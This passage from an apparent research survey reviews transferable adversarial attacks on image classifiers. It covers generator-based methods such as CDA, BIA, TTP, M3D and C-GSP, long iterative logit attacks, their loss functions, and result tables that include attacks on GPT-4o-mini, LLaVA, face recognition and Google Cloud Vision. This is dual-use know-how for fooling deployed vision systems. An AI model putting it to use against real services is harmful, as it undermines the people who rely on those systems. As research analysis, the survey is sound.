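All of these methods change the signal that reaches the generator from outside. Jeong and colleagues looked at its intermediate layers instead. The usual generator has six residual blocks between the layers that shrink the image and those that enlarge it, and each block adds a correction to its own input. Jeong and colleagues grouped the blocks into early, middle and late pairs, split each block's features into two clusters, and measured how well one cluster matched the object's true outline. The score is the area they share divided by the total area they cover.

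For BIA, the overlap fell from 36.2% in the early blocks to 33.8% in the middle blocks and 30.2% in the late ones. It also fell between the early and late blocks for the other five attacks. Jeong and colleagues conclude that the generator gradually loses information about the object and spreads its perturbation over regions that are less important to other models.

Their remedy borrows a technique called a mean teacher. Alongside the generator being trained (the student), they keep a second copy whose weights θ′ follow a running average of the student's weights θ:

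θ′ ← 0.999 · θ′ + 0.001 · θ

The average covers roughly the last thousand steps, which smooths out short-lived changes. An extra loss then keeps the student's first two blocks close to the teacher's:

sum over blocks 1 and 2 of w_ℓ · max(0, τ − cos(g_ℓ, g′_ℓ))

Here g_ℓ and g′_ℓ are the features of the student and the teacher, w_ℓ is a learned weight and τ is a threshold, set to 0.6. If the cosine similarity is 0.5, the penalty before weighting is 0.1, and if it is above 0.6, the penalty is zero. The training loss is the ordinary attack loss plus 0.7 times the sum of the weighted penalties. After training, the attacker uses only the teacher. The added term lengthened a five-hour training run by 40 minutes and adds no computation at attack time.

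This loss only penalizes differences between the generator and its own recent average. It does not refer to objects, so any benefit to the object's outline is indirect.

### Gains across models and tasks

Jeong and colleagues added the correction to all six attacks. The scores are average accuracy on the 21 unfamiliar classifiers, which get 73.8% right without an attack:

| Attack | Training signal | Accuracy left | With the correction |
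|---|---|---|---|
| CDA | Output scores | 50.3% | 43.4% |
| LTP | Distance between middle-layer features | 48.3% | 42.0% |
| BIA | Cosine similarity of middle-layer features | 45.2% | 44.1% |
| GAMA | BIA's signal plus CLIP | 44.6% | 43.5% |
| FACL-Attack | Middle-layer features with frequency changes | 42.0% | 40.9% |
| PDCL-Attack | Middle-layer features plus CLIP | 42.8% | 42.8% |

The gains are large for the two oldest attacks and about a point or less for the rest. They also depend heavily on which classifier is attacked. With CDA, the correction lowered accuracy by a further 13.4 points on average across the 11 convolutional classifiers, but accuracy rose by 0.2 points across the ten others, which include six transformers. With LTP, accuracy fell further in both groups, by 8.0 and 4.5 points. The correction seems to have helped CDA's generator learn to exploit something that convolutional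 networks share and the other designs mostly lack.

The one-point gain for BIA looks unreliable. Over three repeat runs, the corrected version reduced accuracy to an average of 46.1%, a weaker attack than plain BIA, which reduced it to 45.2%. Applying the loss to only one block was also less effective than plain BIA, with accuracy at 47.6% for block 1 and 48.8% for block 2. Keeping a mean teacher without the extra loss gave 48.2%. The repeat runs did confirm an improvement on classifiers of bird species, car models and aircraft, for which the generator had no training images. Accuracy there fell from 51.1% to an average of 47.6%.

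The correction strengthened BIA only slightly on other tasks. It lowered the attacked models' score from 24.8 to 23.4 on semantic segmentation, where they score 74.1 without an attack, and from 24.7 to 24.5 on object detection. It lowered the accuracy of three adversarially trained classifiers by less than a further 0.7 points each.

Tests on vision-language models gave conflicting results. On 400 ImageNet photographs, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini named the right class 34.3% of the time without an attack, 5.0% under BIA and 1.3% with the correction. But the captions that LLaVA 1.5, an open model, wrote for attacked photographs scored almost the same as before, and on one standard measure they rose slightly, from 122.7 to 123.1. A caption can still score well with small mistakes that would count as a wrong class, which may account for some of the difference. GPT-4o-mini's low accuracy without an attack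 also suggests that the classification task was a poor fit for it.

### Does a stable outline explain the gains?

To test their account, Jeong and colleagues computed how much the overlap with the object varies from block to block. Among the uncorrected attacks, those with lower variation generally transferred better, though BIA had the highest variation and left the attacked models with only the third-highest accuracy. This evidence is weak because it comes from six attacks that differ in many other ways.

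The changes under the correction fit less well. LTP gained 6.3 points although its variation rose from 2.59 to 2.98. PDCL-Attack's variation fell the most, from 2.08 to 0.71, but it gained only 0.07 points. Jeong and colleagues suggest that PDCL's CLIP loss already pushes the generator towards similar changes, so the correction adds little. That might explain PDCL-Attack's small gain, but it doesn't explain LTP's result. The measure is also odd, because a generator whose features matched the object equally badly in every block would count as perfectly stable.

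Their pictures complicate the account further, because the corrected generator's early features show the object less vividly than the baseline's do. Jeong and colleagues describe this as deliberate compression, which keeps a coarse outline and lets the later blocks place stronger noise on the object. That may be right, but it is different from claiming that the generator preserves the object better. The averaging may simply stop the generator from exploiting short-lived weaknesses of the surrogate, which would help transfer whether or not outlines are involved.

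### Mistakes that the attack puts right

An attack sometimes accidentally corrects the victim model's mistake. If a classifier labels a pelagic cormorant "albatross" and the perturbation changes the label to "pelagic cormorant", the fooling rate goes up even though the new label is correct. Jeong and colleagues propose measuring such cases separately with the Accidental Correction Rate (ACR), the share of originally misclassified images that the victim classifies correctly after the attack.

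The attack success rate here covers only the images that the victim originally got right. If the victim's accuracy without an attack is a, then

accuracy after the attack = a · (1 − success rate) + (1 − a) · ACR

Suppose a victim classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly. With a success rate of 50% and an ACR of 10%, it keeps 450 of its correct answers and gains 10 from the 100 it had wrong, so its accuracy under attack is 46%. For a single victim, the ACR can therefore be calculated from the success rate and the accuracy before and after the attack. It is useful because many papers report only one of these numbers.

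Jeong and colleagues trained the corrected BIA generator with a budget of 10 and attacked the bird, car and aircraft classifiers with several budgets:

| Budget | Accuracy left | Attack success rate | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89.9% | 1.9% | 9.3% |
| 4 | 85.0% | 7.9% | 14.4% |
| 8 | 60.1% | 30.9% | 12.0% |
| 10 | 47.1% | 49.0% | 9.7% |
| 16 | 23.0% | 75.2% | 5.6% |

The ACR rises and then falls as the disturbance gets stronger. A slight disturbance can change a nearly tied prediction to the right label, but a strong one overwhelms all the labels, including the right one.

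At a budget of 4, the classifiers' accuracy fell from 90.9% to 85.0%, yet Jeong and colleagues report a net gain of 6% in correct predictions. They get this figure by subtracting the success rate from the ACR, which is a mistake because the two rates apply to groups of very different sizes. The ACR of 14.4% covers only the 9% or so of images that the classifiers had originally got wrong, so about 1.3% of all images were corrected. The success rate of 7.9% covers all the rest, which means that about 7.2% of all images became misclassified.

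The correction lowered each of the six attacks' average ACR on unfamiliar classifiers, by 0.03 to 1.57 points. Working out how much of the remaining ACR is due to the attack would require the ACR of random noise of the same size, because noise must also push some borderline classifications the right way.

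## Does the attacker need data like the victim's?

Most of the attacks so far used a surrogate and a generator trained on ImageNet, against a victim that had usually been trained on ImageNet too. Jalwana and colleagues (2025) object that attacks described as black-box often depend on the victim's training data and on knowing its number of classes, so published results don't show how strong the attacks would be without that knowledge. A real attacker may lack photographs like the victim's, a surrogate trained on such photographs, or both. Lacking the photographs matters much less than lacking the surrogate.

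### Training on paintings and comics

In *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019), Naseer, Khan and colleagues trained generators on about 80,000 paintings, 50,000 comics or 10,000 chest X-rays, and used them to alter ImageNet photographs. Their method, CDA, trains the generator against a frozen classifier, as GAP does. The generator redraws the whole image, and a projection like PGD's then brings each pixel value back within the budget. CDA differs from GAP mainly in its loss, which compares the classifier's scores for the altered image with those for the original.

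The images need no labels, because the classifier's own prediction for each original image can serve as the label y. An ImageNet classifier has no class for most of what appears in a comic, but it always predicts some class, and the generator learns to change that prediction.

CDA's loss is a relativistic version of cross-entropy. Let a_k be the classifier's score for label k on the original image and a′_k its score on the altered one. The generator maximises

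−log( exp(a′_y − a_y) / Σ_k exp(a′_k − a_k) )

Ordinary cross-entropy has the same form but uses a′_k alone. The relativistic loss depends only on how much the perturbation has changed each score.

This changes the gradient on the score for y. Its size is 1 − p with cross-entropy, where p is the probability of y on the altered image, and 1 − r with the relativistic loss, where r is the fraction inside the logarithm. Suppose a classifier with 1,000 classes gives y a probability of 0.999 and the generator hasn't changed the image yet. The cross-entropy gradient is only 0.001. In the relativistic loss, all 1,000 differences are zero, so r is 1/1,000 and the gradient is 0.999.

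Naseer and colleagues argue that larger gradients make training more efficient and the attack stronger. But they train with Adam, an optimiser that rescales gradients, so the balance of gradients between images probably matters more than their overall size. Under plain cross-entropy, images that the classifier already gets wrong dominate training. GAP's logarithm corrects this imbalance, and the relativistic loss also corrects it at the start of training by giving all images nearly equal weight.

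Replacing cross-entropy with the relativistic loss raised the fooling rate on VGG-16 from 79.2% to 87.0% in an ablation that used ResNet-152 as the surrogate and paintings as training images. The rate rose by 7 to 9 points on three other classifiers. Because the baseline was plain cross-entropy, the ablation doesn't show whether the relativistic loss is better than GAP's loss.

### Unfamiliar images and unfamiliar surrogates

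The abstract of the CDA paper reports success rates as high as 99% for generators trained on paintings, cartoons or medical images. That sounds as if the attacker needs nothing like the victim's data. But in the runs that came close to 99%, the surrogate had learned from ImageNet, and only the generator's images came from elsewhere. Naseer and colleagues ran a separate test with a surrogate that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays. These are the fooling rates on VGG-19, an ImageNet classifier, with a budget of 10:

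| Surrogate | Generator trained on ImageNet photographs | On paintings | On comics | On chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 99.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% | not reported |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 93.3% | 85.9% | 88.8% | not reported |
| DenseNet-121, chest X-rays | not reported | 47.1% | 48.5% | 40.8% |

Random noise with the same budget fooled VGG-19 23.6% of the time. Replacing the photographs with paintings or comics lowered the attack's fooling rate by at most about 7 points, and by almost nothing when the surrogate was VGG-16. Replacing the surrogate lowered it by around 40 points or more. An attacker who had only X-rays for both the surrogate and the generator did worst, fooling ResNet-50 22.0% of the time, compared with 18.1% for noise.

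Fooling rates also overstate the X-ray surrogate's strength, because they include photographs that VGG-19 already got wrong. Under the attack trained on paintings, VGG-19 still classified 46.7% of the photographs correctly. It got 64.7% right under noise and gets about 71% right with no attack.

The CDA paper's conclusion gives higher figures, about 88% and 72%, for attackers with no knowledge of the victim's data. Those figures were measured at a budget of 32, at which noise alone fooled VGG-19 61.1% of the time.

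### Why longer training can hurt

Naseer and colleagues also trained a generator on paintings to fool Inception-v3, and measured how often it fooled two versions of another network, one ordinary and one adversarially trained. With more passes through the paintings, the generator fooled the ordinary version more often and the adversarially trained version less often.

The surrogate was an ordinary classifier, so longer training made the generator better at exploiting the features that ordinary classifiers rely on. Naseer and colleagues argue that the hardened network had learned to resist such perturbations during its own training. Their pictures fit this account, showing perturbations that are smooth early in the generator's training and later fill with strong local patterns.

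Blurring had a similar effect to stopping early. With a budget of 16, the generator trained on paintings succeeded against three hardened classifiers 64.8% to 74.6% of the time. Slightly blurring its output before the projection raised this to 75.9% to 85.2%. On three ordinary classifiers that it hadn't trained against, the same blur lowered success from about 99% to between 93.6% and 98.5%. Blurring is easy to apply, but an attacker needs a hardened model to test on to know when to stop training.

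### Victims with an unfamiliar task

CDA's main tests gave the generator unfamiliar images but used a victim trained on ImageNet. *Beyond ImageNet Attack* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) instead gives the attacker all of ImageNet and classifiers trained on it, while the victim has been trained to recognize other things, such as bird species, car models, aircraft types or house numbers. The attacker doesn't know the victim's classes or training data and can't query the victim. The generator alters photographs of a kind it may never have seen.

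The attack, BIA, disturbs the surrogate's intermediate features because a loss on the last layer would tie the generator to ImageNet's labels. Tests with ResNet-152 as the surrogate support this. Attacking a late layer worked best against other ImageNet classifiers, a middle layer against the bird, car and aircraft classifiers, and an early layer against victims trained on small or simple images.

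BIA has two optional additions. Random normalisation shifts and rescales the pixel values by random amounts before they enter the surrogate, which imitates datasets with different brightness and contrast. The attention module averages the surrogate's channels at each position and multiplies the features there by the result. If the average is 4 on a bird's head and 1 in the sky, changing the features on the head affects the loss far more than changing those in the sky. Averaging also reduces the influence of the few channels that respond to the wrong part of the picture.

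The table shows the average accuracy of nine bird, car and aircraft classifiers under attack with a budget of 10. Without an attack, it is 90.9%.

| Surrogate | CDA | BIA | BIA with random normalisation | BIA with attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 69.9% | 51.1% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| VGG-19 | 63.6% | 58.7% | 47.8% | 42.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 57.4% | 47.1% | 38.7% | 41.6% |
| DenseNet-169 | 61.9% | 29.2% | 27.7% | 20.8% |

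The choice of surrogate mattered more than either addition. Switching plain BIA's surrogate from VGG-16 to DenseNet-169 lowered victim accuracy by 22 points, while adding the attention module with VGG-16 lowered it by 10. Training against four surrogates at once also made the attack much stronger, reducing one bird classifier's accuracy under plain BIA from 53.0% to 29.2%.

The attack had little effect on some victims. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, BIA cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.8% to 57.4%, but accuracy on house numbers fell only from 96.0% to 90.4%.

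In another experiment, the attacker had no ImageNet data. Zhang, Li and colleagues trained a BIA generator on 5,794 bird photographs, with a bird classifier as the surrogate. The generator left CIFAR-10 accuracy at 82.6%, and they concluded that a generator needs a large dataset such as ImageNet, but their results on cars and aircraft don't support such a general conclusion. On two car classifiers, the bird generator left an average accuracy of 68.3%, slightly below the 70.0% left by the ImageNet generator with VGG-16. On two aircraft classifiers, it left 57.9%, compared with 53.6% for the same ImageNet generator. The bird surrogate came from the same training framework as these victims, which may have helped. ImageNet generators with better surrogates beat the bird generator on both tasks.

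### FACL-Attack and NAT

Yang, Jeong and Yoon (2024), in *FACL-Attack*, start from the idea that datasets differ mostly in their coarsest and finest patterns, while the middle frequencies carry shapes that many datasets share. They split each training image into frequency bands and randomise the lowest and highest. They also add a second loss to BIA's, which the generator minimises:

cos(z_mid, z′_mid) − cos(z_outer, z′_outer)

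z and z′ are the surrogate's features for the original and altered images, computed from either the middle band or the two outer bands. The loss pushes the two images' middle-band features apart and keeps their outer-band features close together.

With VGG-16 as the surrogate, randomisation and the extra loss together lowered the nine classifiers' average accuracy from 51.1% to 44.1%. Randomisation alone lowered it to 46.2% and the extra loss alone to 45.4%, so their effects overlap considerably. The randomisation is also less selective than its description suggests. It rescales the outer bands by at most 1%, but first adds random noise to the whole image, including the middle band. This noise may account for much of the benefit.

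NAT responds to Nakka and Alahi's observation that feature losses concentrate on a few similar neurons. In a VGG-16 layer with 512 channels, LTP's generator left about 83% of the channels largely unaffected and put the same circular texture on every image. NAT trains a separate generator for each channel j, which maximises the change in that channel alone:

‖f_ℓʲ(x) − f_ℓʲ(x̂)‖²

Training 512 generators in full would take too long. Nakka and Alahi first train each one on about 3% of ImageNet, rank them by how well they fool DenseNet-121, and then train the best 40 on all of ImageNet. The first stage takes 15 minutes per generator, or 128 hours for all 512 on one graphics card. At the same speed, the second stage would take about 320 more hours.

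The next table compares the attacks on the same nine classifiers, all with VGG-16 as the surrogate and a budget of 10. It shows the classifiers' average accuracy under each attack.

| Attack | Earlier papers | Nakka and Alahi |
|---|---|---|
| GAP | 79.3% | 69.8% |
| CDA | 69.9% | 70.7% |
| BIA | 51.1% | 50.9% |
| LTP | 49.9% | 50.1% |
| FACL-Attack | 44.1% | 44.1% |
| BIA with random normalisation | 43.2% | not included |
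| BIA with attention | 40.7% | not included |
| NAT, one query | – | 40.9% |
| NAT, 10 queries | – | 18.0% |
| NAT, 40 queries | – | 12.4% |

FACL-Attack and NAT look like clear advances over BIA only because neither comparison includes BIA's own variants. BIA with attention, published in 2022, did better than FACL-Attack and about as well as one NAT generator. A difference of a point or two means little here, because when Zhang, Li and colleagues repeated their runs with five random seeds, results on single bird, car and aircraft classifiers had a standard deviation of about 0.4 to 2 points. The two figures for GAP differ by almost 10 points. Nakka and Alahi found no public copy of GAP and trained their own, so the strength of a baseline can depend heavily on who trained it.

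NAT's advantage is clearer on ImageNet, where Nakka and Alahi tested 41 classifiers. One generator fooled 16 convolutional networks 84.0% of the time on average, compared with 71.5% for LTP. On 18 hybrid and other efficient designs, the rates were 53.6% and 35.4%. Transformers were much harder to fool. NAT fooled the seven tested 25.0% of the time, compared with 18.9% for the best earlier attack.

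With several queries, the attacker sends the victim the output of one generator after another, and the attack counts as a success if any of them works. This is realistic if the attacker can see the victim's answers or needs only one attempt in ten to get through, but it isn't a fair comparison with the other attacks, which got one attempt each. The generators also complement each other less than the low figures suggest, because they often fail on the same photographs. If ten generators each left 40.9% accuracy and failed independently, the victim would classify about 0.01% of the photographs correctly against all ten, but it classified 18.0% correctly.

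### No labels and no pretrained surrogate

All the attackers in that table have a classifier trained on more than a million labelled photographs. *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* (2020) studies a "no-box" setting, where the attacker has no such classifier and only a few images from the same problem domain as the victim's. The attacker also can't inspect the victim, query it or see its training set. *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks with Training-free Hybrid Image Transformation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proposes an attack that needs no training.

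An attacker might have a surrogate model but no images. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (2025) describes a universal attack for this case. The attack samples regions of the pattern it is building and uses them in place of the missing images, because universal patterns already contain shapes that the surrogate recognises.

*PGA* (2026) brings generators to the no-box setting. The attacker has a few thousand unlabelled images and trains both the surrogate and the generator from scratch.

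A standard way to train a network without labels is to make two altered copies of each image, for example by cropping and recolouring it, and reward the network for giving both copies similar outputs. With so few images, training can end in a degenerate solution, such as nearly the same output for every image, and the generator can't learn much from such a surrogate. PGA therefore uses a curriculum, starting with easy tasks and moving on to harder ones, with slightly perturbed copies added later in the surrogate's training. The generator then learns to disturb the surrogate's features across the whole image and region by region, while another loss keeps the pattern consistent between regions.

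*Generative attack in complex real-world scenarios* (2026) instead trains the generator with a curriculum. Its method, GACRS, selects simpler training images first and more complex ones later. It also groups objects into clusters when choosing text for CLIP, so it isn't limited to two kinds of object per scene, as GAMA is. But GACRS relies on CLIP, so an attacker without pretrained models can't use it.

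The PGA experiments also include BIA, with a surrogate trained from scratch in the standard way. The victims are 14 ImageNet classifiers, nine of them convolutional networks and five transformers or networks of fully connected layers (MLPs). With a budget of 16, the average success rates were:

| Images available to the attacker | BIA, convolutional | PGA, convolutional | BIA, transformers and MLPs | PGA, transformers and MLPs |
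|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 from ImageNet | 54.2% | 71.4% | 33.0% | 47.5% |
| 2,000 from ImageNet | 52.7% | 67.6% | 30.0% | 42.5% |
| 4,000 paintings | 54.0% | 62.4% | 32.1% | 41.7% |
| 4,000 flowers | 54.1% | 64.4% | 32.7% | 43.7% |

BIA did equally well when trained on ImageNet photographs, paintings or flowers. PGA did 7 to 9 points better against convolutional networks when trained on ImageNet photographs than on the other two, but it beat BIA with all three. Most of its lead comes from its better surrogate. Training BIA's generator against PGA's surrogate raised success on convolutional networks from 54.2% to 65.4%, and PGA's own generator training added another 6 points.

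These rates are not comparable with the earlier ones, which used a budget of 10. At a budget of 16, Naseer and colleagues found that random noise alone changed 23% to 34% of the labels on three ImageNet classifiers. The rates are also averages, and success varied widely between victims. With flowers as the training images, *PGA* succeeded 84.8% of the time on MobileNet-v2, a small convolutional network, but 20.4% of the time on the transformer Swin-B.

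PGA also depends on choosing a good layer of the surrogate to disturb. The best layer, in the middle, gave the 71.4% in the table, while the earliest layer tested gave 39.0%. An attacker with no other classifier can't compare layers this way and has to rely on the general finding that middle layers transfer best.

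## Can a generator force a chosen label on a model it has never seen?

The attacks in the last section succeeded if the model gave any wrong label. Forcing a particular wrong label on an unfamiliar model is much harder. The perturbation has to raise that label's score above every other, and the changes that do this vary more from model to model than the changes that lower the right label's score.

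Suppose the surrogate and the victim both give a photograph scores of 5 for "dog", 3 for "wolf" and 0 for "fire truck". A perturbation lowers "dog" by 3 on both models, but raises "fire truck" by 4 on the surrogate and only 2 on the victim. The surrogate then outputs "fire truck" and the victim outputs "wolf". The attack works on the victim if any wrong label will do, but fails if the attacker wanted "fire truck".

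Yang, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks*, measured both outcomes for generators that they trained to produce the label "sea lion" with a budget of 10:

| Surrogate | Victim | Label changed | Labelled "sea lion" |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | VGG-16 itself | 95.3% | 83.5% |
| VGG-16 | VGG-19 | 90.1% | 38.6% |
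| VGG-16 | ResNet-152 | 35.2% | 0.1% |
| ResNet-152 | VGG-16 | 83.9% | 29.8% |

Even between the two VGG networks, most of the photographs that changed label became something other than a sea lion.

The choice of target label also matters. In *On Success and Simplicity*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) ran an iterative attack with cross-entropy loss. It succeeded 89.9% of the time when the target was the label ranked second for the photograph, and 25.1% of the time when it was the label ranked last of 1,000.

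### Matching images of the target class

Cross-entropy rewards any change that makes the surrogate more confident in the target label, even one that exploits the surrogate's quirks. In *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (2021), Naseer, Khan and colleagues instead train the generator so that the surrogate responds to altered images as it does to real images of the target class. Their method, TTP, slightly blurs the generator's output and clips it to the budget.

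During training, TTP pairs each altered image with a real image of the target class. If the surrogate gives label k a probability of p_k on the altered image and q_k on the real one, the loss is

Σ_k (p_k − q_k) · log(p_k / q_k)

This matching loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, summed in both directions. Suppose a model gives a real fire truck probabilities of 0.80 for "fire truck", 0.15 for "tow truck" and 0.05 for "dog", and gives the altered image 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. Cross-entropy is only 0.02, which leaves little for training to improve. The matching loss is 0.48, mostly because the altered image's probability for "tow truck" is too low. Resemblances between classes, such as fire trucks and tow trucks, probably vary less between models than the exact border around a class does.

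Two more losses have the same weight. One applies the matching loss to rotated, cropped or recoloured copies of the photographs, which the generator also attacks. The other computes the cosine similarity between each altered image and the altered copies within a batch, does the same among the real target images, and penalises differences between the two sets.

When the surrogate is an ordinary ImageNet classifier, the "features" that TTP compares are the 1,000 output scores. The training signal therefore still comes from the classification layer, although Naseer and colleagues say that TTP doesn't depend on the surrogate's class boundaries. Their claim fits better when the surrogate is MoCo, a network trained without labels. TTP with MoCo still transferred better than GAP and CDA did with a surrogate trained on labels.

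Each generator targets one label. Naseer and colleagues trained each one for 20 passes through 50,000 photographs, and also used 1,300 images of the target class. The table shows success rates with a perturbation budget of 16, averaged over ten target labels and four classifiers not used in training. DIM is an iterative attack that randomly resizes and pads the image before computing each gradient.

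| Surrogate | DIM | GAP | CDA | TTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 1.9% | 11.4% | 11.6% | 37.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | 7.1% | 40.2% | 46.8% | 60.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 12.4% | 64.2% | 69.4% | 79.7% |

With 100 target labels and a ResNet-50 surrogate, TTP averaged 74.3% and CDA 55.7%. Replacing the 50,000 photographs with paintings lowered TTP's average with that surrogate only slightly, from 79.7% to 77.5%, but the attacker still needed real images of the target class.

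TTP almost always failed against hardened classifiers. It forced the chosen label 4.6% of the time on one adversarially trained ResNet-50 and 0.6% of the time on a more strongly hardened one.

### Training against two surrogates that disagree

Zhao, Chu and colleagues (2022), in *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks*, start from a bound on how often a targeted attack can fail. Let E(h, h′) be the share of altered images on which classifiers h and h′ give different labels. Let s be the surrogate, b the victim, and t an imaginary classifier that always outputs the target label. E(b, t) is then the attack's failure rate on the victim, and

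E(b, t) ≤ E(s, t) + E(s, b) ≤ E(s, t) + max E(h, h′)

where the maximum covers every pair of classifiers that do the task well. The left inequality holds because the victim can only miss the target if the surrogate misses it or the two disagree. The right one holds because the surrogate and the victim are one such pair. The published theorem adds a small term for estimating these rates from a limited sample.

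If the attack fails on the surrogate 2% of the time and no two classifiers disagree on more than 10% of the altered images, it fails on the victim at most 12% of the time. Most attacks reduce only the 2%. The method, M3D, also tries to reduce the 10%. It starts with two copies of a trained classifier and alternates between two steps:

- Update the generator so that both surrogates output the target label and their outputs differ as little as possible.
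- Update the surrogates so that their outputs on the altered images differ as much as possible, while they still classify the original photographs correctly.

In the same test as TTP, M3D forced the chosen label 74.6% of the time with VGG-19, 91.9% with DenseNet-121 and 93.6% with ResNet-50. The two methods made victim models misclassify about equally often, so M3D's advantage is in getting them to predict the chosen label.

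In an ablation with ResNet-50, a generator trained with cross-entropy against one fixed surrogate averaged 77.6%. Using two trainable surrogates raised the average to 80.4%, and training them to disagree raised it to 93.6%. The generator trained against one fixed surrogate was only two points below TTP, so much of TTP's lead over GAP may come from training details, such as the blur, rather than from matching the target class.

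The bound motivates the design but guarantees little in practice. Two networks of the same architecture can't represent every good classifier, so their disagreement may be far below the true maximum. That maximum can also be very large. The ResNet-50 generator succeeded 98.3% of the time on an ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.85% on a strongly hardened one, so the two models disagreed on at least 97% of the altered images. If the set of good classifiers includes both, the bound allows the attack to fail almost every time.

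M3D may also succeed for the simpler reason that its training probably hardens the surrogates a little. They can disagree about an altered image only if at least one of them partly resists the attack. Other research has found that slightly hardened surrogates make targeted attacks transfer better.

Zhao, Chu and colleagues also tried 100 altered images for each of five targets on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returns up to ten labels per image. The target or a related label appeared for 38% of M3D's images on average and 12% of TTP's. The scoring was generous in places, with "dog" counted as a match for "bulldog", for example.

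### Does a longer iterative attack do as well?

Zhao, Liu and Larson argue that iterative attacks looked weak at targeted transfer because researchers stopped them too early, usually after 20 steps or fewer. They ran 300 steps and replaced cross-entropy with a simpler loss, −z_t, where z_t is the surrogate's raw score (its logit) for the target label. The attack needs no training and no data beyond the image being attacked.

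With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and DenseNet-121 as the victim, cross-entropy and the logit loss gave similar success rates after 20 steps, 26.9% and 29.3%. After 300 steps, the rates were 42.6% for cross-entropy and 72.5% for the logit loss.

Zhao, Liu and Larson attribute the difference to the size of the gradient. As the surrogate's probability for the target label approaches 1, cross-entropy's gradient on z_t shrinks towards zero, while the logit loss keeps it at 1. Gradient size can't be the whole explanation, because their attack rescales every gradient and then uses only its sign, so a small gradient moves the image as far as a large one unless rounding errors overwhelm it. The two losses' gradients also point in different directions, since cross-entropy both raises the target's score and lowers the competing labels' scores, while the logit loss only raises the target's.

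*Logit Margin Matters* (2023) found that the logit loss keeps raising the target label's score and its lead over other labels, though the other labels' scores rise too. *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024) reports better transfer after adjusting the scores before computing the loss.

Zhao, Liu and Larson then compared their attack with TTP, using either ResNet-50 or four ResNets together as surrogates:

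| Budget | Attack | DenseNet-121, one surrogate | VGG-16, one surrogate | DenseNet-121, four surrogates | VGG-16, four surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | TTP | 79.6% | 78.6% | 92.9% | 89.6% |
| 16 | Logit loss | 75.9% | 72.5% | 99.4% | 97.7% |
| 8 | TTP | 37.5% | 46.7% | 63.2% | 66.2% |
| 8 | Logit loss | 44.5% | 46.8% | 92.6% | 87.0% |

TTP performs best only with one surrogate model and the larger perturbation budget. Zhao, Liu and Larson suggest that TTP draws recognisable parts of the target object, which a small budget doesn't allow.

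The logit attack took about three seconds per image. TTP's training passes a million photographs and a million altered copies through the surrogate for each target label. That requires as many gradients as running the logit attack for 300 steps on each of about 6,700 images, not counting the generator's own computation. An attacker with fewer images per label would use less computation with the logit attack.

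Yang and colleagues replied using a different surrogate, Inception-v3. With a budget of 16 and eight target labels, the logit attack averaged 3.2% success on six unseen classifiers and took 3.9 seconds per image, while their generator averaged 51.1% and took 15 milliseconds. This is consistent with the results of Zhao, Liu and Larson, whose attack also transferred badly from Inception-v3, with at most 5.3% success. Generators have a clear advantage when the surrogate poorly represents other models, but a long iterative attack can match or beat TTP when the surrogate is ResNet-50 or several networks together.

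A stronger iterative attack made little difference. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) adds a loss that makes the features of an image more similar to those of a part of it. In a later test using Yang and colleagues' protocol, its success rate averaged 4.3% with Inception-v3 as the source model.

M3D's experiments don't include the logit attack, and the two were tested on different photographs, so their results can be compared only roughly. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, M3D reached 94.4% on DenseNet-121, against 75.9% for the logit attack. The logit attack reached 99.4% with four surrogates. *Improving Sustainability of Adversarial Examples in Class-Incremental Learning* (2025) attributes the recent popularity of generative targeted attacks to better transferability, though this advantage depends on the surrogate.

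### One generator for many labels

TTP and M3D would need 1,000 generators to cover ImageNet's labels. Yang and colleagues' method, C-GSP, gives the generator the target label as a second input. A small network turns the label into a list of numbers, which C-GSP copies to every position of the image's feature grid. Training draws a random label for each photograph and minimises cross-entropy for that label. C-GSP computes each pixel change as ε · tanh(f), where f is the generator's raw output. Because tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the change stays within the budget ε without clipping, which would cut off the gradient abruptly.

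A single generator can't target every label well. An earlier network, MAN, covered all 1,000 labels but transferred poorly. Yang and colleagues instead trained 20 generators on 50 labels each. They found that similar labels interfere with each other in training, so they grouped dissimilar ones together, judging similarity by the weights of the surrogate's last layer. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, their method had an average success rate of 29.1% over all 1,000 labels, compared with 2.0% for the logit attack.

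The idea also works on faces. With a single target identity, C-GSP made the face recogniser FaceNet accept one person's photograph as another's in 65.2% of attempts, compared with 38.8% for DIM.

In *CLIP-Guided Generative Networks for Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attacks*, Fang, Kong and colleagues (2024) replace the label with a description. Their generator, CGNC, receives CLIP's encoding of a phrase such as "a photo of a sea lion". The encoder mixes in a shortened version of this encoding, and the decoder uses the full version through cross-attention, which lets each part of the image draw on the description to a different degree. To target a single label, they fine-tune the generator for five more passes while randomly masking a fifth of the perturbation, so that the attack doesn't rely on a few regions.

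*Dual-Flow* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model, which is much larger than the usual generator. It first runs a pretrained diffusion model for several steps to move the photograph partway towards noise. A fine-tuned copy, given the target label, then moves it back, and clipping keeps the result within the budget. In training, each backward step predicts the finished image, and the surrogate's loss on that prediction updates the copy, so later steps can improve on earlier ones. The attack needs several network passes per image but no gradients from the victim.

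The table gives average success on six unfamiliar classifiers for eight target labels and a budget of 16:

| Attack | Networks for eight labels | Inception-v3 surrogate | ResNet-152 surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit loss | none | 3.2% | 9.9% |
| CDA | 8 | 45.1% | 40.7% |
| TTP | 8 | 31.1% | 60.1% |
| C-GSP | 1 | 51.1% | 47.0% |
| CGNC | 1 | 52.8% | 58.4% |
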